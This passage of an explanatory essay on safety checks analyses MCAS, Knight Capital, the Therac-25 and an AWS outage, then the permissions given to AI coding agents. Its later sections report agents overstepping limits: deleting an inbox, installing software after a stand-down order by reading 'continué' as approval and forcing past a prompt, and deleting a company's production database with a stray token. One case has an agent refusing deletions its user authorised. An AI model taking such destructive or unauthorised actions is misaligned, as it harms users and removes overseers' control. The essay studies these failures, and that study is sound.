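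The crew's handling did matter. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, thrust stayed at the take-off setting while MCAS became harder and finally impossible to oppose. The growing speed would also have made it harder to turn the hand wheel, the only way to move the stabiliser with the electric trim off. The aircraft would probably have been controllable if the pilots had reduced thrust and, before switching off the electric trim, applied more nose-up trim. But they had to work this out in minutes with the column shaking, and they would not have needed to if MCAS had stopped after one activation. The NTSB is probably right that the flight was recoverable, but that is little evidence that the design was acceptable.

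### Four million trades in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and it lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

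The fault was in an order router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, originally counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting step elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg.

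In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had previously switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, flagged orders on that server activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it no longer counted completed trades. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but the router never received this information.

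The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably not have caught the error. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

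Knight had a limit that prevented the router from trading at prices more than 9.5% away from the best available, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limit, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

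Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, technicians tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

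The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls on individual orders and on their total exposure. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). In its earlier reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router went wrong.

| | MCAS | Knight's router |
|---|---|---|
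| Single-action limit | 2.5° of stabiliser movement at low speed, 0.65° at high speed | A price limit, which did not cover these orders |
| Cumulative limit | None, apart from the stabiliser's mechanical stop | $2 million on one account, with no link to the router |
| Feedback used | One angle-of-attack sensor; any use of the trim switches counted as a reset | None on completed trades |
| Means of stopping | Switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor | Disconnection by staff, who had no written procedure for it |

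### Working out a cumulative cap

If L is the limit on one action, a system that acts n times can do as much as n × L. To bound the total, the software needs to remember what it has already done. It can then allow a new action of size x only if

S + P + x ≤ C

where S is the total that has already taken effect, P is the total sent but not yet confirmed, and C is the cap. P matters because a fast system can send a great deal before the first confirmation comes back. The position limits that Knight set for some of its trading groups left out orders still waiting in the market.

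Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million cap would have stopped the router in less than a second. Even a $100 million cap would have stopped it in about 40 seconds, and if losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. The cap would have had to work automatically, because a person who took five minutes to react to a breach would have let through about another $740 million.

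After its October 2025 outage, Amazon added a rate limit to restrict how quickly an automatic process could remove capacity. A rate limit gives people time to step in, but it does not cap the total, which keeps growing until they do. If Knight's router had run at a hundredth of its speed, it would still have built up about $66 million of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. MCAS moved the stabiliser at a steady 0.27° a second, and the stabiliser still reached its stop.

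For MCAS, a designer also has to decide whether the pilots' corrections should reduce the total. Suppose the stabiliser starts at 5 units, each activation moves it down by 2.5, and the pilots then trim back 1.5. The table shows the position at the end of each activation.

| Activation | No cap | 2.5° cap, corrections subtracted | 2.5° cap, corrections ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
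| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | No movement |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | No movement |

Without a cap, the second activation reaches the position at which the Lion Air aircraft began its rapid descent. A cap that subtracts the pilots' corrections keeps the stabiliser from reaching that position, but MCAS can go on undoing those corrections indefinitely. A cap that ignores the corrections is better here, because once MCAS reaches it, the pilots can trim back to 5 units without opposition.

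On flight 302, the first activation would have used about 2.4° of such a cap. The second would have stopped almost as soon as it began, at 05:40:22, more than three minutes before the recordings end. After that, the system could not have pushed the aircraft further out of trim. The crew would still have had a shaking column, unreliable instruments and an aircraft that was already out of trim, so the cap might not have saved them.

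### When the system needs to act strongly

A tight limit can stop a system from doing its job. Boeing raised the MCAS limit because less air flows over the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The Qantas computers had so much control over the elevators because a real stall calls for a quick and firm response. Similarly, a stockbroking firm may need to trade heavily in a crash to reduce its own risk.

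One answer is to vary the limit with the conditions, as Boeing did by allowing less movement at high speed. This is sensible, but it doesn't limit how often the system acts. Another is to require better evidence before a strong action. After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false angle of attack. It also capped MCAS's input at a level that pilots can always physically override with the control column.

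With these changes, if one sensor fails, the pilots lose MCAS even if they are close to a stall. Boeing could accept this because MCAS is needed only in unusual manoeuvres, and because losing it changes how the column feels without taking control away from the pilot. The same choice would be much harder for a function that the aircraft could not fly without.

In trading, a broker that has reached its cap can block orders that would enlarge a position but still allow orders that would shrink it. Knight would have needed this, because a cap that blocked every order would also have prevented it from selling the shares it had bought by mistake.

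## When a technical check fails to stop an action

A cumulative cap, like any other gate, works only if the action has to pass through it and the check uses current information. When an action does harm despite a check, investigators need to know whether the check ran, what it tested and whether a failed result could have stopped the action.

### What a sound gate needs

Much of the theory behind technical checks comes from computer security, which tries to stop people from reading or changing information without permission. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder imagine a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a guard at its only door. Three of their eight design principles apply to almost any technical check.

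*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed since.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses an action unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because users soon complain when a programmer forgets to permit something legitimate. In a system that allows actions by default, nobody may notice in normal use that a programmer forgot to forbid something dangerous.

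*Least privilege* means that every program and user has only the permissions needed for the job. It limits the damage when another gate fails.

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become standard security practice but that complete mediation had "failed to thrive". One reason is probably that checking every access takes time.

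A *reference monitor* is a single component that carries out complete mediation. James Anderson described it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Every access must go through the monitor, and it must be tamper-proof and small enough to test thoroughly. A monitor can meet all three requirements and still enforce the wrong rule.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

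A *confused deputy* is a program that someone misleads into using its own authority on their behalf. Tymshare's check was correct about the compiler's permission, but it should have tested the user's. Hardy rejected the obvious fix, a list of file names for the compiler to refuse, because someone would have to update it whenever the directory gained a sensitive file. Tymshare instead let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

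Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and permit its use. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. But a ticket records a permission granted earlier, so the system needs a way to cancel it. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that cancelling someone's access while they are using a file may badly disrupt their work, but letting them finish may expose sensitive data.

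### Six ways a gate can fail

Most gate failures fit one of six types. The list is informal, and a single accident can involve several of them.

| Failure | Example | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | MCAS had no limit on its total movement | The design has no check between the command and its effect |
| Bypassed | MCAS overrode the interlock that pilots could trigger by pulling back | A check exists, but the log shows the action without a result from it |
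| Out of date | Amazon's software applied an old plan that had passed a check earlier | Timestamps place a relevant change between the check and the action |
| Checking the wrong thing | Tymshare's system tested the compiler's permission instead of the user's | The check passes again on the same input, but what it tests does not settle whether the action is safe or allowed |
| Too broad | An AI agent holds a credential that reaches far beyond its task | The permission covers much more than the job required |
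| Merely advisory | Knight's $2 million account limit could not stop an order | The log shows a warning or a failed check, followed by the action |

The type of failure determines the repair. Running a check more often helps if its information was out of date, but not if it tests the wrong thing. For example, CrowdStrike's validator, which passed a faulty update in 2024, would have passed it again on a second run.

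### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government documents.

The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it spread a weak beam with magnets. For X-rays, it fired a current about 100 times greater at a metal target, and a filter then weakened and evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. It also had a third position for lining up the patient with a mirror and a light, and the beam was supposed to stay off in that position. The main danger was a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

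The Therac-20 radiation therapy machine had mechanical interlocks and separate electrical circuits that guarded against unsafe operation. In its successor, the Therac-25, the manufacturer AECL gave much of that job to software written by a single programmer. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

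On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. Leveson and Turner explain how the software handled this:

1. One routine read the original entry, loaded the X-ray beam settings and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
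2. The routine was meant to look for edits throughout this time, but a programming error made it stop looking after the first of several short delays.
3. When the operator changed the entry to electrons, a separate routine moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The first routine missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
5. No check compared the settings with the turntable, and the screen displayed "beam ready".

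The patient was due to receive a radiation dose of 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The radiation overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the screen showed an underdose and the unexplained message "Malfunction 54". The machine had only paused, and the operator could resume treatment with one key. She pressed the key, as she had after many harmless pauses, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. On 11 April the same fault gave another patient in Tyler an overdose, and he died within three weeks.

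At least three checks failed in Tyler. The software treated the entry as complete once the cursor had reached the bottom line, but did not confirm that the cursor was still there, so its record was out of date when the operator went back to edit. No check compared the beam with the turntable, and the pause was only advisory. Another check did shut off the beam, but only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds, long enough for a massive overdose.

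The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students started using it. He traced the problem to their unusual ways of editing the settings. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. This is unusually good evidence for hardware interlocks, because the two machines were similar and had the same software fault.

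### The counter that returned to zero

A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it back.

While the machine waited for this command, a routine ran repeatedly, adding 1 to a variable called Class3 each time. As Leveson and Turner describe, the software checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the command when Class3 was zero, and the machine fired a concentrated beam at the mirror, which scattered it onto the patient. He was due to receive 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer,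 and died in April from complications related to the overdose.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the accident at first, and simple arithmetic shows why. If one pass in 256 was dangerous and a tester gave the command at a random moment, the chance of missing the fault in 100 attempts was

(255/256)^100 ≈ 0.68

A careful tester could easily have concluded that the machine was sound.

The turntable check worked, but the software bypassed it. AECL fixed this by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusal by default, the deeper fault was that the software treated zero, the value an overflow produces, as permission. If zero had meant "not yet checked", the same overflow would probably have caused only a brief delay.

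### Why the early repairs failed

AECL had several chances to find these faults. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce what had happened. They suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, and redesigned the switches so that a single switch failure would not give a wrong reading. AECL told hospitals that this made the machine safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, but admitted to the FDA that it was not sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause, because the later accident in Yakima was so similar.

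The Hamilton clinic's consultant recommended a separate sensor for the turntable in September 1985, and Canadian regulators asked for one in November, but AECL did not install it. The regulators also wanted dose-rate faults to force a full reset, but AECL kept the one-key restart and cut the number of times an operator could use it from five to three.

AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement also made the next accident harder to recognise. When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns after treatment in December 1985, AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused them. The hospital's physicist later said the claimed improvement was why the staff had not suspected an overdose.

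After the second accident in Tyler, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and tape its switch open. This blocked the known way of triggering the fault but left the faulty code in place. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. AECL then began a longer programme of repairs and was still negotiating the details with the FDA when the second Yakima overdose happened.

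AECL's quality assurance manager said that the planned changes would have prevented that overdose if AECL had already installed them. This is plausible, but the most likely reason they would have worked is that they included a new circuit to shut off the beam after a single high pulse, whatever the software did. Correcting the data-entry fault would not have repaired the counter, so the manager's claim gives little support to fixing bugs one at a time.

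In February 1987 the FDA decided that it could not expect to find every fault in the software, and it insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. By July AECL had agreed to the interlock, the position sensor and the pulse circuit. These devices measure the turntable's position or the radiation directly, so engineers do not have to know in advance which programming error will put the machine in the wrong state. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each flaw as it was discovered had not made the machine safe.

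Hardware can fail too. In the original turntable switches, one broken connection could make the position ambiguous. A hardware interlock helps mainly because it is independent of the software, so an overdose requires both a software error and a failed interlock. Leveson found in *The Therac-25* (2017) that companies were still often replacing hardware interlocks with software 30 years after the accidents.

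### The plan that was no longer the newest

On the night of 19 October 2025, a check that had gone out of date disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. The fault began in the address records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that converts names into the numerical addresses of servers.

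AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep these records current, the Planner and the Enactor. The Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the servers that should receive traffic. Three copies of the Enactor apply the plans to the directory. They run independently in separate locations so that the others can continue if one fails.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, one Enactor had unusually long delays after making this check. The table shows what happened next, using invented plan numbers.

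| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan at DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | | 99 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying its updates to other addresses while the Planner produces newer plans | | 99 |
| 3 | Still retrying | Applies plan 140 to every address | 140 |
| 4 | Reaches the main address and replaces plan 140 with plan 100 | Starts a clean-up of very old plans | 100 |
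| 5 | | Deletes plan 100 | None: the record is empty |

The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a later plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand, and other services took much longer to recover.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The main address record becomes empty, and new connections to DynamoDB in the region fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
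| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary repairs let some internal services connect |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the records; customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers begin to restart the system that manages AWS's physical servers, which cannot clear its backlog |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start some new virtual servers again |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings again reach new virtual servers at normal speed |
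| 2:20 p.m. | AWS counts the disruption as over, after 14 and a half hours |

The first Enactor's check was out of date. The clean-up checked how old a plan was when it should have checked whether the plan was in use. This second failure probably caused most of the harm. An old plan would have sent traffic to an old list of servers, many of which were likely still working, and a later plan could have replaced it. AWS's system also appears to have had no check to stop it from emptying the record of such an important service.

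AWS had each Enactor replace a plan in a *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail, so two Enactors could not leave a mixture of plans at one address. But the transaction did not include the check on the plan's age, which allowed the old plan to replace the new one in full.

AWS's Support Center failed in a different way, blocking legitimate customers even though AWS had designed it to fail open. If the system that supplied account details gave no successful response, the Support Center was meant to let customers in without it. That night the system returned invalid responses instead, and the Support Center acted on them. Designers who choose between fail-open and fail-closed also have to decide how the gate will detect that a check has failed.

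AWS's summary does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* pointed out. AWS engineer Craig Howard gave more detail in a talk that December. According to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, he described unusual delays in obtaining locks and a race between three Enactors, not the two in the summary. The locks were there to let only one Enactor make a change at a time. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) observes that technology meant to improve reliability contributed to the failure. The race did require more than one Enactor, but if AWS had run only one, nothing could have taken over when it failed.

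### Between the check and the action

Engineers call this kind of fault *time of check to time of use*. The system confirms a condition at one moment and relies on it later, when it may no longer hold. If relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of r per second, the chance of at least one change during a gap of t seconds is

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

Suppose a condition changes once every ten minutes on average. If one second passes between the check and the action, the risk that the condition changes in between is about 0.17%. If five minutes pass, the risk is 39%. A system can therefore run safely for years while its gaps are short, then fail on the first day something slows it down. This calculation understates the risk if an attacker is involved, because the attacker can choose when to make the change.

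The simplest remedy is to check again just before acting. This shortens the gap but doesn't quite close it, because another program can still make a change between the second check and the action. To close it, the system has to perform the check and the action as one indivisible step. In the AWS case, the instruction to the directory could have been:

replace the current plan with plan n only if the current plan's number is lower than n

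The directory would have rejected plan 100 because plan 140 was already in place. The clean-up would have needed a similar instruction, to delete a plan only if no address was using it. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25's software tested and set a shared variable in separate steps, so another routine could act between them.

If each recheck takes 5 milliseconds, 200,000 rechecks made one after another add almost 17 minutes. Locks prevent changes between the check and the action, but they make other programs wait, and the first Enactor was slow partly because other Enactors were blocking its updates. An indivisible step also depends on one authoritative record of the current state, and AWS had given the Enactor few dependencies so that it could still work during a serious failure. If that record is unavailable, the system must either stop making changes or make them unchecked. For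 address records, stopping is usually better, because the last good plan will continue to work for a while.

Software cannot make a physical action indivisible. A radiotherapy beam stays on for some time, and the turntable could move during that time even if the first check was perfect. The gate therefore has to keep checking during the action and cut the power as soon as the condition fails, as the circuits added to the Therac-25 were designed to do.

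AI agents are especially prone to this fault because they often read something, spend seconds or minutes deciding what to do, and then act on what they read. A web page can change in that time. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers found the problem in ten open-source agents that operate web browsers.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a set of 66 realistic tasks to study the vulnerability that arises when data can change between a check and the action that relies on it. They tried three remedies together: rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring whether the relevant data had changed, and fusing tools so that the check and the action happened in a single call. The share of the agents' runs that contained the vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Fusing tools is in principle the most promising of the three because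 the agent no longer spends time thinking between the check and the action, but the fused tool must still carry out both as one indivisible operation.

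## Permissions given to AI agents

The checks on the Therac-25 and in AWS's address system were code or hardware, while many of the limits on an AI agent are only written instructions. The agent's model usually follows them, but nothing blocks a prohibited action when it doesn't.

### Where an agent's power comes from

An agent's language model produces only text. When that text names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to delete a folder, the software around the model runs the tool. A coding agent often runs on the user's own computer under the user's account. Unless something restricts its access, it can open any file the user can open and use any login the user has saved.

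| Source of power or limit | What it is | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| User's account | The files, programs and saved logins on a computer | The operating system |
| Token | A string of characters that an online service accepts in place of a password | The service |
| Tool settings | Lists of permitted and forbidden commands, and prompts that ask for approval | The scaffolding |
| Sandbox | A closed-off area that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach | The operating system or sandbox software |
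| Written instructions | The system prompt, a file of project rules, or the user's messages | Nothing, apart from the model's compliance |

A service checks what a token allows, but usually can't tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent it. An agent that can read a file can also read any token in it, so a forgotten token can give the agent access that nobody authorised. A sandbox that protects local files but leaves the network open won't stop an agent with the right token from deleting a remote database.

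Written and coded rules also fail differently. Suppose a model obeys a written rule 99.9% of the time, and each occasion is independent of the others. Over 1,000 occasions, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

One harmless test can expose a coded rule that misses a command, because the rule will usually miss that command every time. A user learns much less from testing a written rule once.

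Written permission is also hard to check afterwards. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) that many agents record a user's authorisation only in the conversation. Their software searched agents' logs for rule violations and caught at least one in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. When they changed the agents to record authorisations and other security details as structured data, the figure rose to 79.8%.

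### Thirty failures from public reports

People who use agents do not always know which limits on an agent the software enforces. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied what happens when users are wrong about this. The study used problems that users of three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI) had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

Yan first picked 16 reports for close reading. A wider search then returned 1,161 reports, including those 16, and a script ranked them by how clearly each described a consequential action, an expectation of control, and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked reports outside the original 16. From these 106 reports, Yan reconstructed 30 episodes. For each episode, Yan compared the boundary the person had relied on with the one the software enforced, and classified the gap as one of four types.

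| Type of gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules in a subfolder loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| Soft instruction treated as hard | 5 | A user asked to see a list before the agent deleted old notes, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
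| Unseen capability: the person did not know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in the records of ten code changes |
| Broken hard control: the person understood an enforced control correctly, and it failed | 3 | An agent ran a command that the user had forbidden in its settings |

In Yan's worked case, a developer wanted to prevent Gemini CLI from ever deleting a Git branch, a separate line of work in a code project. The developer wrote deny rules for this and other dangerous commands, and the tool's listing showed 14 rules loaded and active. The agent then deleted a local branch on two occasions. Another contributor reproduced the problem and found that the software had loaded the rules but did not enforce them on shell commands, the typed instructions that an agent sends to the operating system.

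Yan graded this evidence as "reproduced" because nobody had located the defect in the source code. Yan rated each action's possible consequences before coding its actual ones, to limit hindsight bias. Deleting the branch scored high on potential harm because it destroys any work that exists nowhere else. The actual damage was smaller because a remote copy survived.

Yan also recorded the stage at which each boundary failed.

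| Stage | What happens there | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The scaffolding loads the rules that the model reads | The subfolder's safety rules never loaded |
| Permission | The software applies allow and deny rules and handles approvals | The 14 deny rules did not block a shell command |
| Interface | The screen and the tools give information to the person and the agent | A tool's note wrongly said that the user or a formatting program had changed some files, and told the model to keep quiet about it |
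| Executor | The command runs | After a command to move folders failed, the agent deleted the originals, and five project folders were lost |
| Saved state | The software stores and reloads settings, snapshots and schedules | A stored snapshot brought back data that the user had filtered out |
| Recovery | The user resumes or restores earlier work | A resumed task showed an old history as the current one |

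The stage indicates where a repair is needed. For example, a better deny rule would not have helped the user whose subfolder rules never loaded. The agent edited files through shell commands, which bypassed the loading step, and one command inserted an invisible faulty character into a document. By the time the user noticed the corruption days later, it had reached the backups.

Hidden controls can also block too much. One user gave Codex full access and told it never to ask for approval, yet it refused deletions that the user had explicitly authorised. A hidden policy attached to that task had overridden the visible setting.

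Yan concludes that making controls more reliable would not fix most of these failures, and that users need to see what each control covers. The 17-to-3 split supports this, but it depends on one person's judgement. Loading rules from subfolders was a documented feature, so another coder could reasonably have called the failure to load them a broken control. Yan planned to recode about a fifth of the episodes as a check but did not do so. With only one coder, nobody can calculate agreement between coders, which researchers have measured for HFACS. An AI assistant proposed codes, though Yan made the final decisions. The evidence for one of the three broken controls, a schedule limited to 17 runs that reportedly started 116, is the user's own reading of the logs.

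The sample cannot show how common such failures are or which product is safest. Yan deliberately favoured well-documented cases, and new kinds of failure were still appearing in the last batch. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, but Yan included only cases with real consequences, so a case where the user caught a bad command in time would probably not have qualified. A more informative result is that 16 of the 30 people noticed only after damage had occurred.

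### An instruction that got lost

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of an agent that was sorting her email. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for building agents. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that Yue had tried the set-up on a test inbox for weeks before connecting her real one. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

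The real inbox was much larger and triggered *compaction*, in which the scaffolding replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can continue. Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction. It began deleting emails, and she ran to the computer to stop it.

Goldman writes that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the title of *Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database mentions only a reported attempt to delete emails despite commands to stop. The cause is uncertain. Yue had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but said she might have missed something. Anyone with the agent's logs could test her explanation by checking whether the summary still contained the instruction to wait.

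If Yue is right, the weeks of successful trials gave her little reason for confidence, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the step that removed the instruction. Compaction could not have removed a limit set outside the conversation, such as an email login without permission to delete.

### A word taken as approval

In another case, the agent had received and acknowledged a clear refusal. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university laboratory that used six AI agents. The main agent, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing a tool for software developers immediately. A second agent, which reviewed the main agent's work, objected that nobody had examined the security risks. The lead researcher agreed to wait, and the reviewing agent told the main agent to "stand down".

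Six hours later the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion and asked for any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a technical problem. The researcher replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began in the same turn, without waiting for a reply. Over the next nine minutes or so, it made five attempts:

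1. It started an ordinary installation, which stopped at a prompt that needed an answer.
2. It ran the command again with an option that accepts every prompt. This installed 107 components and overwrote the registry of the agent's 17 existing skills.
3. It installed a package for the whole computer.
4. It tried to set up a login for the new tool, but the computer could not find the program.
5. It tried to install system software as an administrator, and the operating system refused.

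The researcher then noticed and told the agent to stop. The refusal at step 5 was the only permission check that blocked the agent. The prompt at step 1 was a weak check because the agent could answer it by adding one word to the command.

About 18 hours after the incident, the reviewing agent found and removed the package from step 3. It missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which a fuller investigation discovered days later.

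The agent's instructions were partly to blame. It was supposed to ask about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking", and the instructions did not specify which came first. Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the enthusiastic thread led the agent to act rather than ask. This is only a hypothesis, since one incident cannot establish it, and the agent had wanted to install the tool before it saw the thread. The ambiguous wording would have mattered much less if the earlier refusal had been a setting that blocked the installation.

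### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. In April 2026 an agent deleted the company's *production* database, the live one its customers relied on. Reports disagree on the date. The founder, Crane, calls 23 April "the day before our incident" in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* and refers to a Friday afternoon, so the deletion happened on 24 April.

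The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in *staging*, a separate environment for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. In a file unrelated to the task, it found a token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

These observations are well supported, but what the agent believed about the system's state is less certain. In an explanation written afterwards, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same storage volume. This explanation fits the events, but the only direct evidence for it is the agent's own account.

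A single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands, deleted the volume and the backups attached to it. Crane says this took nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The first of three safeguards that might have stopped the deletion was the agent's written instructions. Crane says that both Cursor's system prompt and the project's rules prohibited destructive steps. However, the rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent evidently treated the principle as applicable afterwards, but even software that enforced the rule as written would have allowed the request.

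The two companies disagree about the second gate, the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. Crane also claims that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway offered tokens limited to a workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

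If Abdelwahab is right, Crane was wrong about environments and projects, but the complaint about operations is stronger. A token for managing the live site's domains would presumably have needed access to production, so it might still have been able to delete the production volume. Least privilege would have required a token that could only change domains. The only fine-grained permissions Abdelwahab describes are for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. In Yan's terms, this is unclear enforcement, because the token worked as built but its owner could not see the full extent of its permissions.

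The third gate was the API, which checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume at once. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects, delayed the same action for 48 hours so that a user could undo it. Railway had therefore already recognised the hazard of accidental deletion but protected only one of the two routes. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the same delay for the API.

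The agent clearly should have reported the mismatch and waited for an answer before acting. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the staging task was urgent, so waiting would have done little harm.

Railway later restored all the data, according to Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware. Crane had published the post after more than 30 hours without knowing whether Railway could recover it. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery does not make the agent's action any safer, because neither the agent nor Crane knew at the time that the deletion was reversible.

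### Two accounts of Kiro

In mid-December 2025 Amazon's engineers let its own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to track their AWS costs, and the system then failed for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would.

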